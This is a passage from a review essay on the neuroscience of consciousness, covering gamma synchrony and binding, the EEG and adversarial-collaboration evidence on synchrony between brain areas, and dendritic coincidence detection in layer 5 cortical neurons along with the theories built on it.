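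Supratim Ray and John Maunsell raised a different difficulty in 2010, when they found that the frequency of gamma rhythms in the primary visual cortex of monkeys rises with the contrast of the image. When contrast varied across a picture, neighbouring patches of cortex oscillated at different frequencies. Two patches running at 40 Hz and 50 Hz go from in step to completely out of step in 50 ms. Most real objects have parts that differ in contrast, so the cells responding to a single object would often be unable to stay synchronised for long. They could still synchronise briefly, but a gamma rhythm cannot provide stable timing across the whole object.

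### Grouping by shared flicker

Experiments on human vision can also test the idea. If the brain groups features by synchrony, people should more easily see parts of a picture as a unit when those parts change in step.

In *Mixed messengers, unified message*, Guttman, Gilroy and Blake (2005) define temporal structure as the time course of changes in some property that distinguishes an object from its background. From experiments with arrays of small striped patches, they concluded that people can group patches that have the same temporal structure even when the patches change in different ways.

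In *Spatial grouping in human vision* (2007), Guttman and the same co-authors compared temporal structure with exact synchrony. Two patches share a temporal structure if their changes follow the same pattern, for example two quick changes, a pause and a third. They are synchronous if their individual changes coincide. The two cues usually occur together, but one patch can follow the other's pattern slightly late, and two patches with different overall patterns can change at the same instants. The researchers concluded that "temporal structure trumps temporal synchrony", as their subtitle puts it.

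The result suggests that the visual system compares patterns over time as well as detecting coincidences. But the researchers controlled the timing of the display and did not record from neurons. The visual system could compare the two time courses using firing rates that rise and fall with each patch, without precise spike timing. The experiment also does not test awareness. Participants could see the patches and had to judge their arrangement, so there were no missed patches to compare with seen ones.

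Even the evidence that people can use fine synchrony for grouping is open to question. Parton (2006) notes that people might have identified the hidden shape from a single frame of the display, without using timing. *High temporal frequency synchrony is insufficient for perceptual grouping* describes displays of moving striped patches in which those in a target area reversed direction together while the rest reversed at random times. People could judge the shape of the target area even when the display ran at 100 frames a second and lasted only 200 ms, which seems to show sensitivity to differences of about 10 ms. However, further experiments highlighted a possible slower cue, which is how long the patches kept moving in one direction, since this varies between regions.

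Parton thinks binding by synchrony would have stronger support if people could group elements using flicker too fast for them to notice. Timing that a person cannot consciously detect would then affect how they organise what they consciously see. Even this would be evidence that synchrony helps to arrange the contents of perception, rather than that it determines whether a content becomes conscious. Cheadle and colleagues tested the reverse effect and found that the spatial arrangement of elements alters people's judgements of when those elements appear. They took this as evidence for binding by synchrony, because cells that synchronise to signal a single object might make its parts appear simultaneous.

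### Seen and missed words

The most influential human evidence linking synchrony to conscious access is an EEG experiment that Melloni, Molina and colleagues (2007) reported in *Synchronization of Neural Activity across Cortical Areas Correlates with Conscious Perception*. They showed 15 people a word for 33 ms between two masks, then a second word 533 ms after the first. Participants pressed a button to indicate whether the two words were the same. Changing the brightness of the masks made the first word visible or invisible. Participants were right 94.5% of the time when it was visible and 52.2% of the time when it was invisible, which was not reliably better than guessing.

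The brain still processed the invisible words. In a separate experiment, 20 people classified visible words as natural or man-made and were 15 ms faster when a masked word just before the visible one belonged to the same category.

To measure synchrony, Melloni and colleagues calculated a phase-locking value for every pair of electrodes. On each trial, the signals at the two electrodes have a phase difference, Δφ, which is how far one is ahead of the other in its cycle. The value is

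PLV = |(1/N) Σ exp(iΔφ)|

where N is the number of trials and the sum runs over them. Each trial contributes an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase difference, and the PLV is the length of the average arrow. If the difference is always 90 degrees, all the arrows line up and the PLV is 1. If it is 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees on four trials, the arrows cancel and the PLV is 0. What counts is therefore a constant delay, which does not have to be zero. At 53 Hz, two sites that always oscillated about 5 ms apart would count as perfectly synchronised.

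Between 80 and 130 ms after the first word appeared, phase locking at 50–57 Hz, averaged over all 2,016 pairs of electrodes, was higher for visible words than for invisible ones. The strength of the gamma oscillations at individual electrodes did not differ. Visible words produced widespread locking between the back, top and front of the head, while invisible words produced very little. Other differences emerged later, including a positive wave that peaked at about 240 ms. Melloni and colleagues proposed that the early burst of long-distance synchrony triggers conscious access and that the later activity reflects memory and expectation.

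The researchers considered whether the synchrony was spurious, caused by scalp electrodes picking up the same source. They thought this unlikely because the phase differences did not cluster around zero and the locking did not weaken with distance.

The finding has several weaknesses. The difference in locking was only just significant (p = 0.044). The researchers also found the relevant window by searching frequencies from 10 to 100 Hz, which tends to exaggerate an effect measured in the same data. Each estimate of phase used 128 ms of signal, so the effect may have begun somewhat earlier or later than 80 ms. The masks also differed in brightness between conditions, so the display was not the same on seen and missed trials. Melloni and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the response to the masks alone, but the subtraction is valid only if the responses to mask and word add together,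 and they may well not, because masking depends on an interaction between the two.

If synchrony triggers access, the second word should also have produced an early burst of locking, because participants could see it in both conditions. Its burst came 185–240 ms after the word appeared, at 63–83 Hz, in both conditions. Melloni and colleagues attribute the delay to the lack of time pressure on the second word and to an overlap with deciding and responding. They may be right, but then neither the timing nor the frequency of the proposed trigger is fixed.

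### Gamma activity and the report problem

Other studies have separated gamma activity from conscious perception more carefully. In one, researchers varied how clear a picture was and whether people had seen it before. People were more likely to report seeing pictures that were clearer or already familiar, but only clarity affected gamma responses in the higher visual cortex. If those responses reflected conscious perception, they should also have been stronger for familiar pictures.

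Michael Pitts and colleagues (2014), in *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes*, varied separately whether people were aware of a stimulus and whether it mattered to their task. Scalp EEG showed no gamma activity for irrelevant stimuli, even when people were aware of them. Gamma activity in the EEG therefore seems to reflect using a percept more than having it, although a small or deep source might have gone undetected.

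These results concern the strength of gamma activity, whereas the theory of Melloni and colleagues concerns synchrony between distant areas, and they also found no difference in strength. Intracranial recordings support a role for long-distance coordination, but not in the gamma band. In one study that Stockart and colleagues review, patients saw masked and unmasked words, and long-range coherence in the beta band (roughly 15–30 Hz) increased for unmasked words. Masked words still produced gamma activity. In another study, connections across the prefrontal cortex strengthened when people consciously saw striped patterns. Stockart and colleagues point out that all of these studies required participants to report what they saw, so the coordination may come after perception.

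### Waking, sleep and anaesthesia

A second body of evidence concerns global states such as wakefulness and deep sleep. Llinás and Ribary (1993), in *Coherent 40-Hz oscillation characterizes dream state in humans*, recorded the magnetic fields of five adults' brains. They found strong, coherent 40 Hz activity in waking and in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, the stage most associated with vivid dreams, and much weaker activity in deep sleep. Sounds and other stimuli reset the rhythm only when people were awake. Llinás and Ribary inferred that dreaming and waking share a mechanism, and that the outside world does not affect it during dreams.

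In one proposal, one set of loops between the thalamus and the cortex supplies the content of experience, while another binds that content into a unity in time, which would require the two inputs to meet on the same cortical cells. Activity at the front and back of the head was out of step by up to 12–13 ms, half of a 25 ms cycle. The 40 Hz rhythm was therefore coherent in the sense measured by the phase-locking value, meaning that the delay between places was stable, but cells at opposite ends of the brain were not necessarily firing together.

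The American neuroscientist E. Roy John gave coherence a more general role. According to Dresp-Langley and Durup, who cite his work in support of their own temporal code, John proposed that a conscious state is one in which the brain represents information by levels of coherence among regions that differ significantly from random fluctuation. The main evidence came from anaesthesia. An index of coherence, with phase locking at 40 Hz, changed as sedation deepened, whichever anaesthetic doctors used, and the frequencies fell as the dose rose. Coherence was absent in dreamless slow-wave sleep.

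The link to unconsciousness is weaker than this account suggests, because fast rhythms also occur in deep sleep. In slow-wave sleep, cortical cells alternate about once a second between active periods, called Up states, and silent ones. Mircea Steriade and colleagues found synchronised fast oscillations in the Up states. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks* reports their conclusion that such oscillations are a general consequence of cells being electrically excited and are not special to the waking brain. *Human Gamma Oscillations during Slow Wave Sleep* (Valderrama, Crépon and colleagues, 2012) describes the same kind of activity in people. *High frequency oscillations in human and monkey neocortex* reports that coherence in the beta and gamma bands across several millimetres of cortex was highest in slow-wave sleep, particularly between inhibitory cells, and suggests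 that it may help to consolidate memories.

These recordings need not contradict those of Llinás and Ribary, who measured coherence across the whole head, because a few millimetres of cortex could be highly coherent while distant regions are not. People also sometimes report dreams when woken from slow-wave sleep, so the stage is not a perfect example of unconsciousness. But the results rule out the claim that synchronised gamma activity is sufficient for experience, unless the claim is restricted to long distances. Dreams also pose a problem. *Human Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Shows Local Increases in Low-Frequency Oscillations* (Baird, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2018) reports that high-frequency activity is lower across the brain in REM sleep than in relaxed wakefulness, even though people can have vivid experiences in both.

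Anaesthetics differ in their effects on gamma activity. Ketamine tends to increase it even at doses that leave patients unresponsive, which counts against treating a loss of gamma as the general signature of anaesthesia. This is not a clear case of gamma activity without experience, because ketamine patients often describe vivid dreams afterwards. Long-distance coordination seems more informative than any particular rhythm. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* (2026) reports that slower alpha oscillations persist under anaesthesia while their long-distance synchrony declines. The review also describes gamma activity as mostly local, and alpha and beta as the rhythms that usually reflect widespread synchrony.

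Koch moved away from rhythms as a marker of consciousness. In *Neural correlates of consciousness* (2016), he, Marcello Massimini and others concluded that some candidate neurophysiological markers had "proved illusory". They saw more promise in measures of how differentiated and integrated brain activity is.

All this evidence concerns global states, so John's coherence could be necessary for being conscious at all, while something else determines which contents an alert person sees.

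### Synchrony between areas in the 2025 test

The largest experiment on synchrony between brain areas was part of the adversarial collaboration that tested global neuronal workspace theory against integrated information theory. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published each theory's predictions before the results, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Both theories predicted synchrony, but between different areas and for different lengths of time.

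Integrated information theory predicted gamma synchrony within the back of the cortex, between areas that respond to faces or objects and the early visual areas V1 and V2, for as long as a person sees a picture. Workspace theory predicted a brief burst of synchrony, at gamma or beta frequencies, between the face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex, about 0.3–0.5 seconds after the picture appeared.

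The researchers studied 256 people, 120 with fMRI, 102 with MEG and 34 with electrodes inside the skull. Participants looked for occasional targets among clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, which stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The main synchrony tests used pictures that were irrelevant to the task and shown for 1 or 1.5 seconds. They measured how consistent the phase relation was between brain areas, using a measure similar to the phase-locking value that Melloni and colleagues used in 2007.

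*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* reports that neither prediction held on this measure. The electrodes showed increased synchrony between the face and object areas and V1/V2, but it was early, lasted less than 0.75 seconds and was restricted to 2–25 Hz. Most of it resulted from both areas responding to the picture at the same time. The electrodes showed no synchrony of the predicted kind with the prefrontal cortex. MEG detected some synchrony with both V1/V2 and the prefrontal cortex, but again only early and at low frequencies.

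The researchers used Bayes factors to judge whether these absences were real or the data were just inconclusive. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the data are five times as likely if there is no effect as if there is one, and researchers usually treat values below 3 as weak evidence. In the electrode data, the factors ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for V1/V2 and from 2.62 to 5.32 for the prefrontal cortex. The MEG data gave factors above 3 against gamma synchrony. The evidence against the predictions is therefore moderate at best, and for some comparisons in the electrode data there is almost none.

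The researchers then tried a different measure, which tracks whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. After removing the direct response to the picture, they found gamma-band links between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and the object areas, at the time that workspace theory had predicted. Object areas had brief links with V1/V2, and face areas had almost none. This analysis was exploratory, and it doesn't measure synchrony in von der Malsburg's sense, because two areas can become more active together without their cells firing at the same moments.

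Workspace theorists and supporters of integrated information theory drew different conclusions. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a reply from the workspace side, counts the link between sensory and prefrontal areas as a confirmed prediction. It also argues that an experiment with only clearly visible pictures could not test the theory's central claims, which concern the difference between conscious and nonconscious processing. The second point is fair, but it applies to the confirmation too, because a link that occurs whenever people see a picture might also occur when they miss one.

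Supporters of integrated information theory mainly blamed the recordings, which had only 12 electrodes in V1/V2 compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the researchers had relaxed the rules for choosing electrodes. The original plan was to use only sites that stayed active the whole time a picture was shown, but the final analysis included sites active in any one of three periods. They added that the predicted frequency may have been wrong, since synchrony did appear at low frequencies. However, that synchrony faded by about 0.75 seconds, while the pictures stayed up for at least a second.

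The shortage of electrodes is a serious limitation because the test of synchrony between V1/V2 and face and object areas depended on four patients. This leaves integrated information theory's prediction more untested than refuted. The results are stronger evidence against the view that sustained gamma synchrony between areas is necessary for seeing, because the pictures were clear, participants looked straight at them, and MEG covered the whole head in a much larger group. No instrument in the study recorded individual neurons, so synchrony among small groups of nearby cells could have gone undetected.

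*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that the experiment's more important lesson concerns the measurements, not the theories. That seems right for synchrony, since two reasonable measures of coordination gave different results in the same patients. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes further tests planned in monkeys and mice, where researchers can place electrodes much more densely in the early visual areas and record the spikes of single neurons.

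## Coincidence detection in single cortical neurons

Synchronous spikes can make a difference only if the neurons receiving them respond differently when inputs arrive together. A coincidence detector is a neuron or circuit that responds strongly only when separate inputs arrive within a short window. The inputs can leave their sources at different times. If spikes take 10 ms longer to arrive from one area than from another, the first area has to fire 10 ms earlier for the spikes to arrive together.

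### Adding up inputs that fade

Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and each of two inputs raises the voltage 0.6 of the way there. Each rise then fades with a time constant of 20 ms, which means that about 37% of it is left after 20 ms. Neither input can make the cell fire alone. If the second arrives Δt milliseconds after the first, the voltage peaks at

0.6 + 0.6 e^(−Δt/20)

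and the cell fires if this is at least 1. That requires e^(−Δt/20) to be at least 2/3, so Δt can be at most 20 × ln 1.5, or about 8 ms. Inputs 5 ms apart bring the voltage to 1.07 and the cell fires. Inputs 12 ms apart bring it to 0.93 and the cell stays silent.

If a neuron's voltage decays with a time constant of 20 ms, and each of two inputs raises it 0.6 of the way from rest to threshold, the neuron will fire only when the inputs arrive within about 8 ms of each other. With a time constant of 200 ms, it would fire for gaps of up to 81 ms. A cell that merely counted its inputs would fire whatever the gap, because the effect of the first input would not decay before the second came. Real neurons fall between pure counting and strict coincidence detection. If each input reached 0.9 of threshold, the 20 ms cell would fire for gaps of up to 44 ms, and if each reached 0.51, the gap would have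 to be under 1 ms. A neuron therefore has no fixed coincidence window, and stronger inputs or a lower threshold will widen it.

This imaginary neuron has only one voltage, so it responds to two bottom-up inputs just as readily as to one bottom-up and one top-down input. A cell must first keep bottom-up and top-down inputs separate to respond specifically when they coincide. The large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex seem able to do this.

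### A second kind of spike in the dendrite

Many top-down signals reach layer 5 cells at the tip of the apical dendrite. Spikes normally start in the output fibre near the cell body, and a small signal from the tip has almost faded by the time it gets there, so the tip seems the worst place from which to influence firing. Yet Larkum reports in *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations* that about 90% of the inputs to the surface layer come from distant regions, which would be odd if these inputs had so little effect.

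Spikes can also start near the top of the apical dendrite. When the voltage there rises far enough, channels open and calcium ions flow in, producing a calcium spike. Unlike an ordinary spike, a calcium spike in a slice of brain tissue can last up to 50 ms, long enough to make the cell body fire several times. Its threshold is high, though, and top-down input alone has difficulty reaching it.

Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, identified a way for a single neuron to combine bottom-up and top-down input. They cut slices from the touch cortex of rats and attached up to three fine glass pipettes to a single layer 5 neuron, one at the cell body and the others on the apical dendrite. Because the pipettes could both record voltage and inject current, the researchers could imitate bottom-up input at the cell body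 and top-down input near the cortical surface, and choose the delay between them.

In one cell, researchers injected 0.3 nanoamperes (nA) into the far part of the dendrite, in a pulse shaped like the effect of a synaptic input. The voltage at the cell body rose by only 1.4 millivolts and the cell did not fire. They then injected current at the cell body, which made the cell fire once. The spike travelled out along the output fibre as usual and also back up the apical dendrite. This back-propagating spike did not set off a calcium spike by itself.

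When they gave both currents, with the dendritic one starting 5 ms after the other, the back-propagating spike and the injected current raised the voltage in the upper dendrite at the same time and together triggered a calcium spike. The calcium spike spread to the cell body, which fired again, so a single output spike became a burst. Without the back-propagating spike, the same cell needed four times as much dendritic current, 1.2 nA, to produce a calcium spike.

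All 27 cells tested behaved this way. On average, the combination produced 2.2 spikes at about 100 per second, and the back-propagating spike lowered the threshold dendritic current to 49% of its usual value. The best time for the dendritic current was 3–7 ms after the spike at the cell body. In eight cells tested at 5 ms steps, the threshold was lowest at a delay of 5 ms. By 10 ms it had risen slightly above its normal level, and it stayed there for roughly another 100 ms.

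Unlike the imaginary neuron, these cells are sensitive to the order of their inputs. If the current at the cell body stands for bottom-up input and the dendritic current for top-down input, the top-down input works best when it arrives just after the cell has begun to fire in response to sensory input. That spike does not help top-down input that arrives 20 ms later.

Excitatory inputs had to arrive within milliseconds of each other to trigger a burst, but inhibition could prevent one for much longer. In all five pairs of cells that Larkum and colleagues recorded, a single spike from a neighbouring inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike and the burst but left the initial output spike intact. Stronger inhibition could prevent a calcium spike, and so the burst, up to 400 ms later.

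Inhibition may also limit how often the mechanism works with real synapses. When the researchers stimulated the fibres in the surface layer instead of injecting current into the dendrite, only three of ten cells produced a full calcium spike. The other seven produced a small one or none, and needed drugs that weaken inhibition to produce a full one. Inhibition is present in an intact brain, so the perfect success rate with injected current probably overstates how reliable the mechanism is.

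### How wide the window is

Later descriptions of this mechanism usually give a window of about 30 ms, several times wider than the 3–7 ms measured in 1999. Larkum uses the 30 ms figure, and so does *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness* (Silverstein, Zolnik and colleagues, 2026), a paper about schizophrenia that Larkum co-wrote. Input strength probably explains some of the difference between the 1999 and later figures. At the lowest current that worked, the delay had to be almost exact, but a stronger dendritic current could trigger a burst at other delays too, much as stronger inputs widen the window of the imaginary neuron.

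The window also varies between layers. Ledergerber and Larkum (2012), in *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes*, repeated the experiment on 26 pyramidal cells in slices of rat touch cortex. A back-propagating spike lowered the dendritic threshold by 41% in layer 5, by about 35% in layer 6, and by about 25% in layers 2/3, where the average fell from about 1.14 to 0.86 nA. Layer 5 cells had the widest window, which included dendritic input that arrived slightly before the spike. Cells in the other layers did not burst after a dendritic spike, at least in slices.

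Even within layer 5, cells differ in which input timing they boost. Rindner, Proddutur and Lur used light of two colours to activate sensory and top-down inputs separately in the posterior parietal cortex, and found individual layer 5 cells that received both. Cells that naturally fire in bursts boosted coincident inputs, while cells that fire at regular intervals boosted only inputs that came one after the other. This is hard to reconcile with the 1999 experiment, in which 21 of the 27 cells were of the regular kind and all of them responded to coincidence. The 1999 experiment used a different cortical area and mostly injected current instead of activating real synapses, and either difference could explain the conflict.

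Neurons in a working brain, however, receive continuous, noisy input rather than isolated pulses. Larkum describes experiments that imitated this and measured how firing rate depended on the current at the cell body. A small additional current in the apical dendrite made this relationship much steeper, so the same increase in bottom-up input produced a larger increase in firing. Silverstein and colleagues point out that this happens even when the dendritic input is weak and not synchronised with the input at the cell body. Under these conditions the two inputs need only be active during the same period. The strict version of the mechanism, with its 5 ms optimum, may describe a special case.

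### Two inputs from the thalamus

Larkum and colleagues saw their finding as a possible mechanism for Rodolfo Llinás's proposal that one thalamic loop supplies the content of experience and another binds it. The proposal requires inputs from two kinds of thalamic nuclei to meet on the same cells. Specific nuclei relay sensory information to the middle layers of a particular cortical area. Nonspecific nuclei receive most of their input from the cortex, project back to it more widely, and connect densely to its surface layer.

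In 2002, Llinás, Leznik and Urbano tested how the cortex responds when specific and nonspecific inputs from the thalamus arrive together. They used slices of mouse brain that preserved the connections between thalamus and cortex, and stained them with a voltage-sensitive dye. Stimulating a specific nucleus that carries touch information activated layer 4 and the deep part of layer 5, while stimulating a nonspecific nucleus activated layers 1, 5 and 6. When the researchers stimulated both at once, the response in layer 5 was larger than the sum of the separate responses. This also happened when they stimulated at about 40 Hz, the rhythm that Llinás associated with waking and dreaming.

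To check that the nonspecific input acted through the surface layer, they cut through the cortex so that only layer 1 still connected the two sides, then stimulated layer 1 directly. Combined with specific thalamic input, this also produced a response greater than the sum of the two separate responses. The result is consistent with the inputs meeting along the apical dendrites, but the dye pools the voltage of many cells and cannot show whether any one of them fired a burst. They also created the coincidence themselves by stimulating both nuclei together, so the experiment does not show whether the two nuclei send signals at matching times in a living brain.

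The two inputs are less separate than the proposal implies. Bast, Guest and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamus enables active dendritic coupling of inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, mapped the synapses from a specific thalamic nucleus onto ten layer 5 cells in rats. About 60% were near the cell body, as expected. But along the main stem of the apical dendrite, the synapses were densest about 0.1 mm below its main branching point, close to where calcium spikes start. A sensory signal can therefore act directly on the calcium zone, without a back-propagating spike.

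### Calcium spikes in living animals

Calcium spikes also occur in living animals. *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons*, published in the same year as the slice experiment, reported large calcium signals in the apical dendrites of rats when researchers stimulated their whiskers, and also during bursts from layer 5 cells. It is much less certain that the calcium spikes arise in the order seen in the slice, with a back-propagating spike meeting top-down input.

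Bast and colleagues recorded from 25 layer 5 cells in anaesthetised rats while a puff of air moved the whiskers. When a cell responded, it fired once on 89% of trials, twice on 8% and three times on 3%. Only 13 of the cells fired twice in response on any trial, and only 8 fired three times. Bursts were more common after the puff than before it, but still uncommon.

To find out where the bursts came from, Bast and colleagues built detailed computer models of three of the recorded cells and embedded them in a model of the surrounding cortex. They varied the wiring and the properties of the cells to produce 660,960 versions, about a tenth of which reproduced the recorded firing without any tuning. In those versions, bursts of three spikes almost always involved a calcium spike, while most bursts of two did not. Calcium spikes occurred on about 3% of trials, matching the rate other researchers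 had measured by imaging 229 cells. Removing the direct input from the thalamus abolished the bursts but not the single-spike responses.

In the models, the thalamus weakly activated the calcium zone about 1.8 ms before the cell's initial spike, so a back-propagating spike could not have prepared it. Other inputs then pushed the zone over threshold. Activity before the puff also mattered, as the dendrites started out about 1.4 mV closer to threshold on trials with three spikes, and removing input to the apical dendrite in the preceding 20 ms made such bursts rarer. Bast and colleagues call this mechanism "TC coupling", for thalamocortical. It still requires inputs to overlap in time, but the sequence differs from the one Larkum and colleagues discovered.

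The evidence for that sequence comes largely from simulations, and Bast and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated it directly by manipulating the inputs of a living cell while recording from its dendrite. Their rats were anaesthetised. Ledergerber and Larkum cite experiments showing far more dendritic activity in layer 5 when rats are awake, so burst rates in anaesthetised animals may be a poor guide to normal perception.

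### Watching voltage in the dendrites

Researchers can now record voltage at the cell body and in several dendrites of the same neuron at once in a living animal. Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues did this in mice (*Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, 2026). They gave a small number of cells an optical voltage sensor and light-sensitive channels that let them trigger spikes. All of the cells were in layer 2/3, because the method reached only about 0.23 mm below the surface.

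Single spikes travelled back along the apical dendrites at about the speed seen in slices, arriving 0.28 mm away after roughly 4 ms. They shrank on the way, by an amount that depended on the cell's recent activity. When Wong-Campos and colleagues made a cell fire repeatedly, the first spike was only about half as large in the far dendrites as later ones. Spikes were largest 50–100 ms into the run, then shrank slightly. The researchers compare the dendrite to an accelerometer, because an increase in firing reaches it more strongly than an isolated spike or steady fast firing does.

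The coincidence mechanism of 1999 needs only one back-propagating spike, but in these mice an isolated spike reached the far dendrite inefficiently. A window that opens when a cell speeds up its firing over tens of milliseconds is also less precise than one that opens 5 ms after a spike. When the researchers puffed air at the whiskers, the dendrites of four cells stayed depolarised for an average of about 220 ms, much longer than the puff. If top-down input can add to such a long depolarisation, its timing need not be precise to a few milliseconds.

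However, results from layer 2/3 cells cannot settle how layer 5 cells behave. In Ledergerber and Larkum's slices, layer 2/3 cells had a narrower coincidence window than layer 5 cells and did not burst. *High-order thalamic inputs to primary somatosensory cortex are stronger and longer lasting* describes recordings in which whisker and top-down signals arriving together at layer 2/3 cells produced a response no larger than the sum of their separate effects. Wong-Campos and colleagues say that their results may not extend to other types of neuron or other brain states.

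For layer 5, the best evidence comes from calcium imaging. Wong-Campos and colleagues cite work by Lou Beaulieu-Laroche and others (2019), who found widespread and highly correlated activity in the cell bodies and dendrites of layer 5 cells in behaving mice. This finding complicates the idea that the apical dendrite acts as a separate receiver for top-down signals. If the dendrite is active nearly whenever the cell body is, its activity may often be just a result of the cell's own spikes. Alternatively, top-down and bottom-up signals may coincide very often in awake animals. Correlation alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Calcium is also an indirect measure of voltage, since small differences in voltage can produce large differences in calcium entry.

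Coupling between a neuron's dendrites and its cell body depends on the state of the brain. The anaesthetic isoflurane decouples them in layer 5 but not in layer 2/3, which proponents of dendritic theories of consciousness consider important. REM sleep, despite its vivid dreams, decouples them in layer 2/3, according to calcium imaging in animals.

Dendrites in other parts of the brain can act more independently. *Dendrites compute independently of cell body* (Mesa, 2026) describes recordings from the hippocampus of mice exploring a virtual environment. When the environment changed completely, the far dendrites of some cells began to respond to the new locations of rewards before the cell body did. The result shows that dendrites can act separately in a behaving animal, but the hippocampus is connected differently from the cortex, so layer 5 cortical cells may not behave this way.

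### Human dendrites

Human cortical neurons are larger than those of rats, and signals fade more along longer dendrites. In 2018 Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues recorded directly from the dendrites of human layer 5 cells. The far part of the dendrite had little influence on the cell body compared with the same part in rat cells, even when it produced its own spikes, and human cells burst less. The researchers attributed the weaker coupling to the length of the cells and a lower density of ion channels.

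If the same holds in an intact human brain, the two input streams would be better separated than in a rat, but their coincidence would be less likely to produce a burst. Most theories rely on bursts, so the result weakens the case for applying the rat experiments directly to human awareness. Coincident inputs could still affect firing rate without producing a full burst.

In 2020 Albert Gidon, Larkum and others described unusual calcium spikes in the dendrites of human layer 2/3 cells. These spikes are largest when the input only just reaches the threshold, and they shrink as the input grows. Two inputs that can each trigger a spike alone may therefore produce a smaller one together, which is roughly the opposite of coincidence detection.

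### Timing at the input, counting at the output

A coincidence window specifies when inputs must arrive, but it does not make the cell's output a temporal code. A layer 5 cell in a slice fires once if the top-down input is missing or late, and two or three times if it arrives in the window. Another neuron could detect this difference by counting spikes over about 30 ms.

The cell discards most of the timing information it receives. If delays of 3 ms and 7 ms both produce two spikes, the two delays cannot be distinguished from the spike count. A response that is either a single spike or a burst can carry at most 1 bit.

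Bursts could still carry information in the gaps between their spikes, which would be a coarse temporal code. Three spikes at 100 per second span 20 ms, and a receiving neuron might respond more strongly to them than to three spikes spread over 200 ms. Bast and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a cell sends one message through its overall firing and another through its bursts. They also report that in an earlier experiment, bursts carried more information about a stimulus than firing rates did. Demonstrating such a code requires comparing responses with equal numbers of spikes, and the coincidence mechanism would work just as well without one.

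Coincidence detection in these cells could trigger conscious access, because the meeting of two inputs could determine whether a content strongly affects the rest of the brain. Testing whether it affects what an animal perceives requires experiments that interfere with the dendrites during perception. The mechanism would still depend on location as well as timing, since the content would depend on which cells burst, and the two inputs must reach different parts of a particular kind of cell.

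## Whether dendritic coincidence decides what is perceived

Two closely related theories propose that if sensory and top-down input together make a layer 5 cell fire a burst, their coincidence may also determine whether an animal perceives a stimulus. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum published dendritic integration theory in 2020. William Phillips developed the idea of apical amplification, which he, Talis Bachmann, Tomáš Marvan and Michal Polák turned into a theory of conscious perception.

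### What the two theories claim

*Dendritic Integration Theory* (Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru, 2020) proposes that cortical areas work out the contents of perception by exchanging signals, but that this processing is unconscious until layer 5 cells connect it to a loop through the thalamus. These cells combine sensory and contextual input and send their output to the nonspecific nuclei of the thalamus, which project back to the cells' dendrites and to much of the rest of the cortex. The paper also proposes that one mechanism explains both conscious states and conscious contents, because the brain's state controls whether dendrites can influence cell bodies, and the contents depend on which cells are taking part.

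The claim has stronger and weaker versions. Closer To Truth's *dendritic integration theory* quotes Suzuki and Larkum's hypothesis that the mechanism is "required for conscious perception". It also quotes a later paper by Aru and others suggesting that consciousness is "possibly even synonymous with" the integration of the two streams, which would make the mechanism sufficient as well as necessary. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness*, call certain receptors on the apical dendrites the "switch of consciousness". Bachmann (2025), in *Context‐Sensitive Conscious Interpretation and Layer‐5 Pyramidal Neurons in Multistable Perception*, is more cautious and leaves open whether the mechanism is a direct correlate of conscious perception or only a prerequisite, because coupling between dendrite and cell body also makes layer 5 cells burst during generalised epileptic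 seizures and non-REM sleep. If so, coupled bursts cannot be sufficient for consciousness.

Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) claim only that a minimum level of apical amplification in the cells representing a content is necessary for that content to become conscious. The chemicals that keep the brain awake make this amplification possible but do not produce perception by themselves.

The two theories also differ over what the apical input contributes. Marvan and colleagues point out that the dendrite sums its many inputs into a single value, which cannot convey what each input was about. The sensory input therefore specifies the content, and the apical input affects whether that content becomes conscious and how bright or loud it seems. In the terms used here, coincidence has a trigger role and almost no content role. They see dendritic integration theory as requiring the two inputs to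 match in content, which they think is unrealistic because some apical input comes from places such as the amygdala that do not represent sensory features. Amplification only requires both inputs to excite the cell at the same time.

Neither theory requires coincidence for every experience. Marvan and colleagues assume that in dreams and hallucinations, apical input can make the cell fire without sensory input. Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Cellular psychology*, call this "apical drive" and distinguish it from amplification and from "apical isolation", in which apical input has no effect on the cell's output. If dreams depend on apical drive, coincidence is at most necessary for perceiving the outside world.

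### Detecting a touch on a whisker

The main evidence for both theories comes from mice. Takahashi, Oertner and colleagues (2016), in *Active cortical dendrites modulate perception*, trained mice to lick for water when they detected a small movement of a whisker. Some movements were easy to detect, some were too weak, and others were near the threshold, so a mouse responded to the same movement on some trials but not others. A psychometric curve shows how often a mouse licked at each strength of movement, and its threshold is roughly the strength at which the mouse responds half the time.

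While the mice did this, the researchers measured calcium in the apical dendrites of layer 5 cells in the touch cortex and recorded spikes from the cell bodies. In a subset of the cells, dendritic calcium rose with the strength of the movement much as detection did. For movements near the threshold, it also predicted whether the mouse would respond. Whyte, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, describe the corresponding result for the cell bodies, where bursts produced by calcium spikes distinguished hits and false alarms, when the mouse licked, from misses and correct rejections, when it did not. The bursts therefore accompanied the mouse's response even when no whisker had moved.

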